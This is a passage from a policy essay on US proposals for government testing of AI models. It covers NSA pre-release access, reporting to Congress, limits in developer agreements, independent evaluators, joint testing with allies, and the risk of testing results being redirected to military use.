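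The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would instead make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, and reviews would include chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The bill would probably stop some dangerous releases that a voluntary scheme would miss. It would also extend the NSA's authority well beyond cyber and give the agency much more information about how companies build their models.

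The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It would let the US centre's evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research their own models do without human review, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Developers could decline to take part. Safety testers badly need this information, but it would also show a government planning a national AGI project which company was closest to automating its own research.

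None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and appear eager to investigate. It is still unclear how the new majority would divide AI testing between civilian and security agencies.

### Reports that outsiders can read

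Hickok complained that the June order required no unclassified summary for Congress. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report on the centre, including its consultations with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If those consultations doubled in a year, members could ask why. But the report would go to the two committees that oversee science and commerce, whose members may not see what the NSA does with the centre's findings.

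A useful summary could briefly state how many models were tested, which agencies handled them, any use of a model outside testing, and how many software flaws agencies found, disclosed and kept secret. A foreign spy would learn little from this. The most important figure is the number of flaws kept secret, which the equities process has never made public.

Reports make the second, third and fourth grades of redirection easier to notice, and an official who expects questions from Congress may hesitate, but reports don't prevent any of the grades. A government could still hide something by moving it to a classified annex or sending the report late. H.R. 9363 leaves publication of individual evaluations to the director's judgment, so the White House could stop publication again by calling the director. The lack of transparency also predates Trump's second term. According to the Congressional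 Research Service, NIST's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### Limits in developers' agreements

A developer has the best chance to control how the government uses its model before handing it over. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the June order makes government access subject to "appropriate" protections, including limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to be negotiated. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

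A strong agreement would let the government use a test model only for evaluation and defence, and would require a separate contract for any operational use. Agencies would have to delete their copies after the test and keep records of who had used them. These terms are aimed at the fourth grade, and are the only proposal here that deals directly with the government borrowing an unguarded model for an operation.

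The developer would still need a way to detect a breach. Keeping the model on its own computers would help, but the developer would then see the testers' classified questions. Running the model on the NSA's computers would keep the questions secret but would also hide any misuse. A third party with security clearances could inspect the records for both sides, and the Federation's research centres might suit that job.

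A company can enforce the agreement by refusing to supply its next model, but a government can punish the company for insisting on its terms, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic. A smaller company that depended on Pentagon contracts might accept whatever terms it was offered.

### Evaluators outside government

Governments could avoid much of the temptation to put models to military use by never holding them. A bill from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to check their safety frameworks. The auditors would get access to company materials and report to the US centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

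Anthropic has reportedly pitched its own AI safety bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other department or agency could suspend it.

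That last provision would deny the Pentagon and the NSA the power to suspend a model, and would require a judge to agree to any suspension. It would also suit Anthropic, which withdrew two models in June on the government's orders. As reported, the draft limits who may suspend a model but not who may use one, so it would block part of the third grade and none of the fourth.

Outside evaluators have a different conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims are now based on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.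 That would help, provided the money didn't come from a government department with an interest in the results.

Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He's right about the tests that most need secret information, such as checking whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct. Cyber tests need less of it, as the publicly available practice puzzles and testing software show. A government that wanted the outside testers' knowledge could still subpoena it or hire the testers.

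### Testing with allies

British and American testers examined OpenAI's o1 together in 2024. H.R. 9363 would let the US centre share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except in countries that American law treats as adversaries. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would add a coalition of allies to work on common standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed shared safety standards and a secure line to China for AI emergencies.

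A foreign partner is useful mainly because it can see and report what the other government does. If the White House suppressed a finding that an American model was dangerous, the British institute might still publish it. If the US centre dropped its tests for loss of control, British staff working beside it would notice. Joint testing would therefore make the first grade, a changed mission, harder to bring about quietly.

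Joint testing by Britain and the United States would do little to keep results from military use, because the two countries already share signals intelligence. A result that reaches GCHQ can reach the NSA, and vice versa. A country outside that intelligence arrangement would be a better observer, but American officials would be less willing to show it an unreleased model. Adding partners also gives spies more places from which to steal a model. Either government can end joint testing by not inviting the other to the next test. A coalition that excludes China also won't convince Chinese officials that testing is only about safety.

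### Keeping security agencies in the dark

Separation could also deprive the country's defenders of knowledge they need. Suppose a civilian tester discovers in May that a new model can take over hospital networks, but a rule stops her from telling the NSA. The NSA might know that a foreign group is already attacking the same hospital software, but it couldn't connect the two facts, and patients may have died by the time the model goes on sale in August.

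People who fear punishment for sharing too much will often share less than the law allows. American intelligence agencies have made this mistake before. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers, but it kept an experienced criminal investigator out of the search because officials misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases. The commission that investigated the attacks found that the rules had not required this.

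Testers need the security agencies as well, as they did when NSA specialists read o1's hacking transcripts.

The best reply is that governments can let testers and security agencies share knowledge while keeping its uses separate. Testers could report a software flaw to the NSA's defenders and the software's maker on the same day, so the agency could act at once but couldn't keep the flaw to itself for long. NSA staff could join a test while a civilian director decided what to test and what to publish. The British institute comes close to this. It employs former intelligence staff, and the National Cyber Security Centre turns its results into public advice.

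This reply allows the second grade of redirection to prevent the third and fourth. The drawback is that an NSA specialist who spends a month learning how to get the most out of a model for defence can use the same prompts in an attack, and a deletion clause can't make her forget them. A government could make her wait a year before working on offensive operations, but few specialists would volunteer on those terms, and the US centre already has trouble keeping staff.
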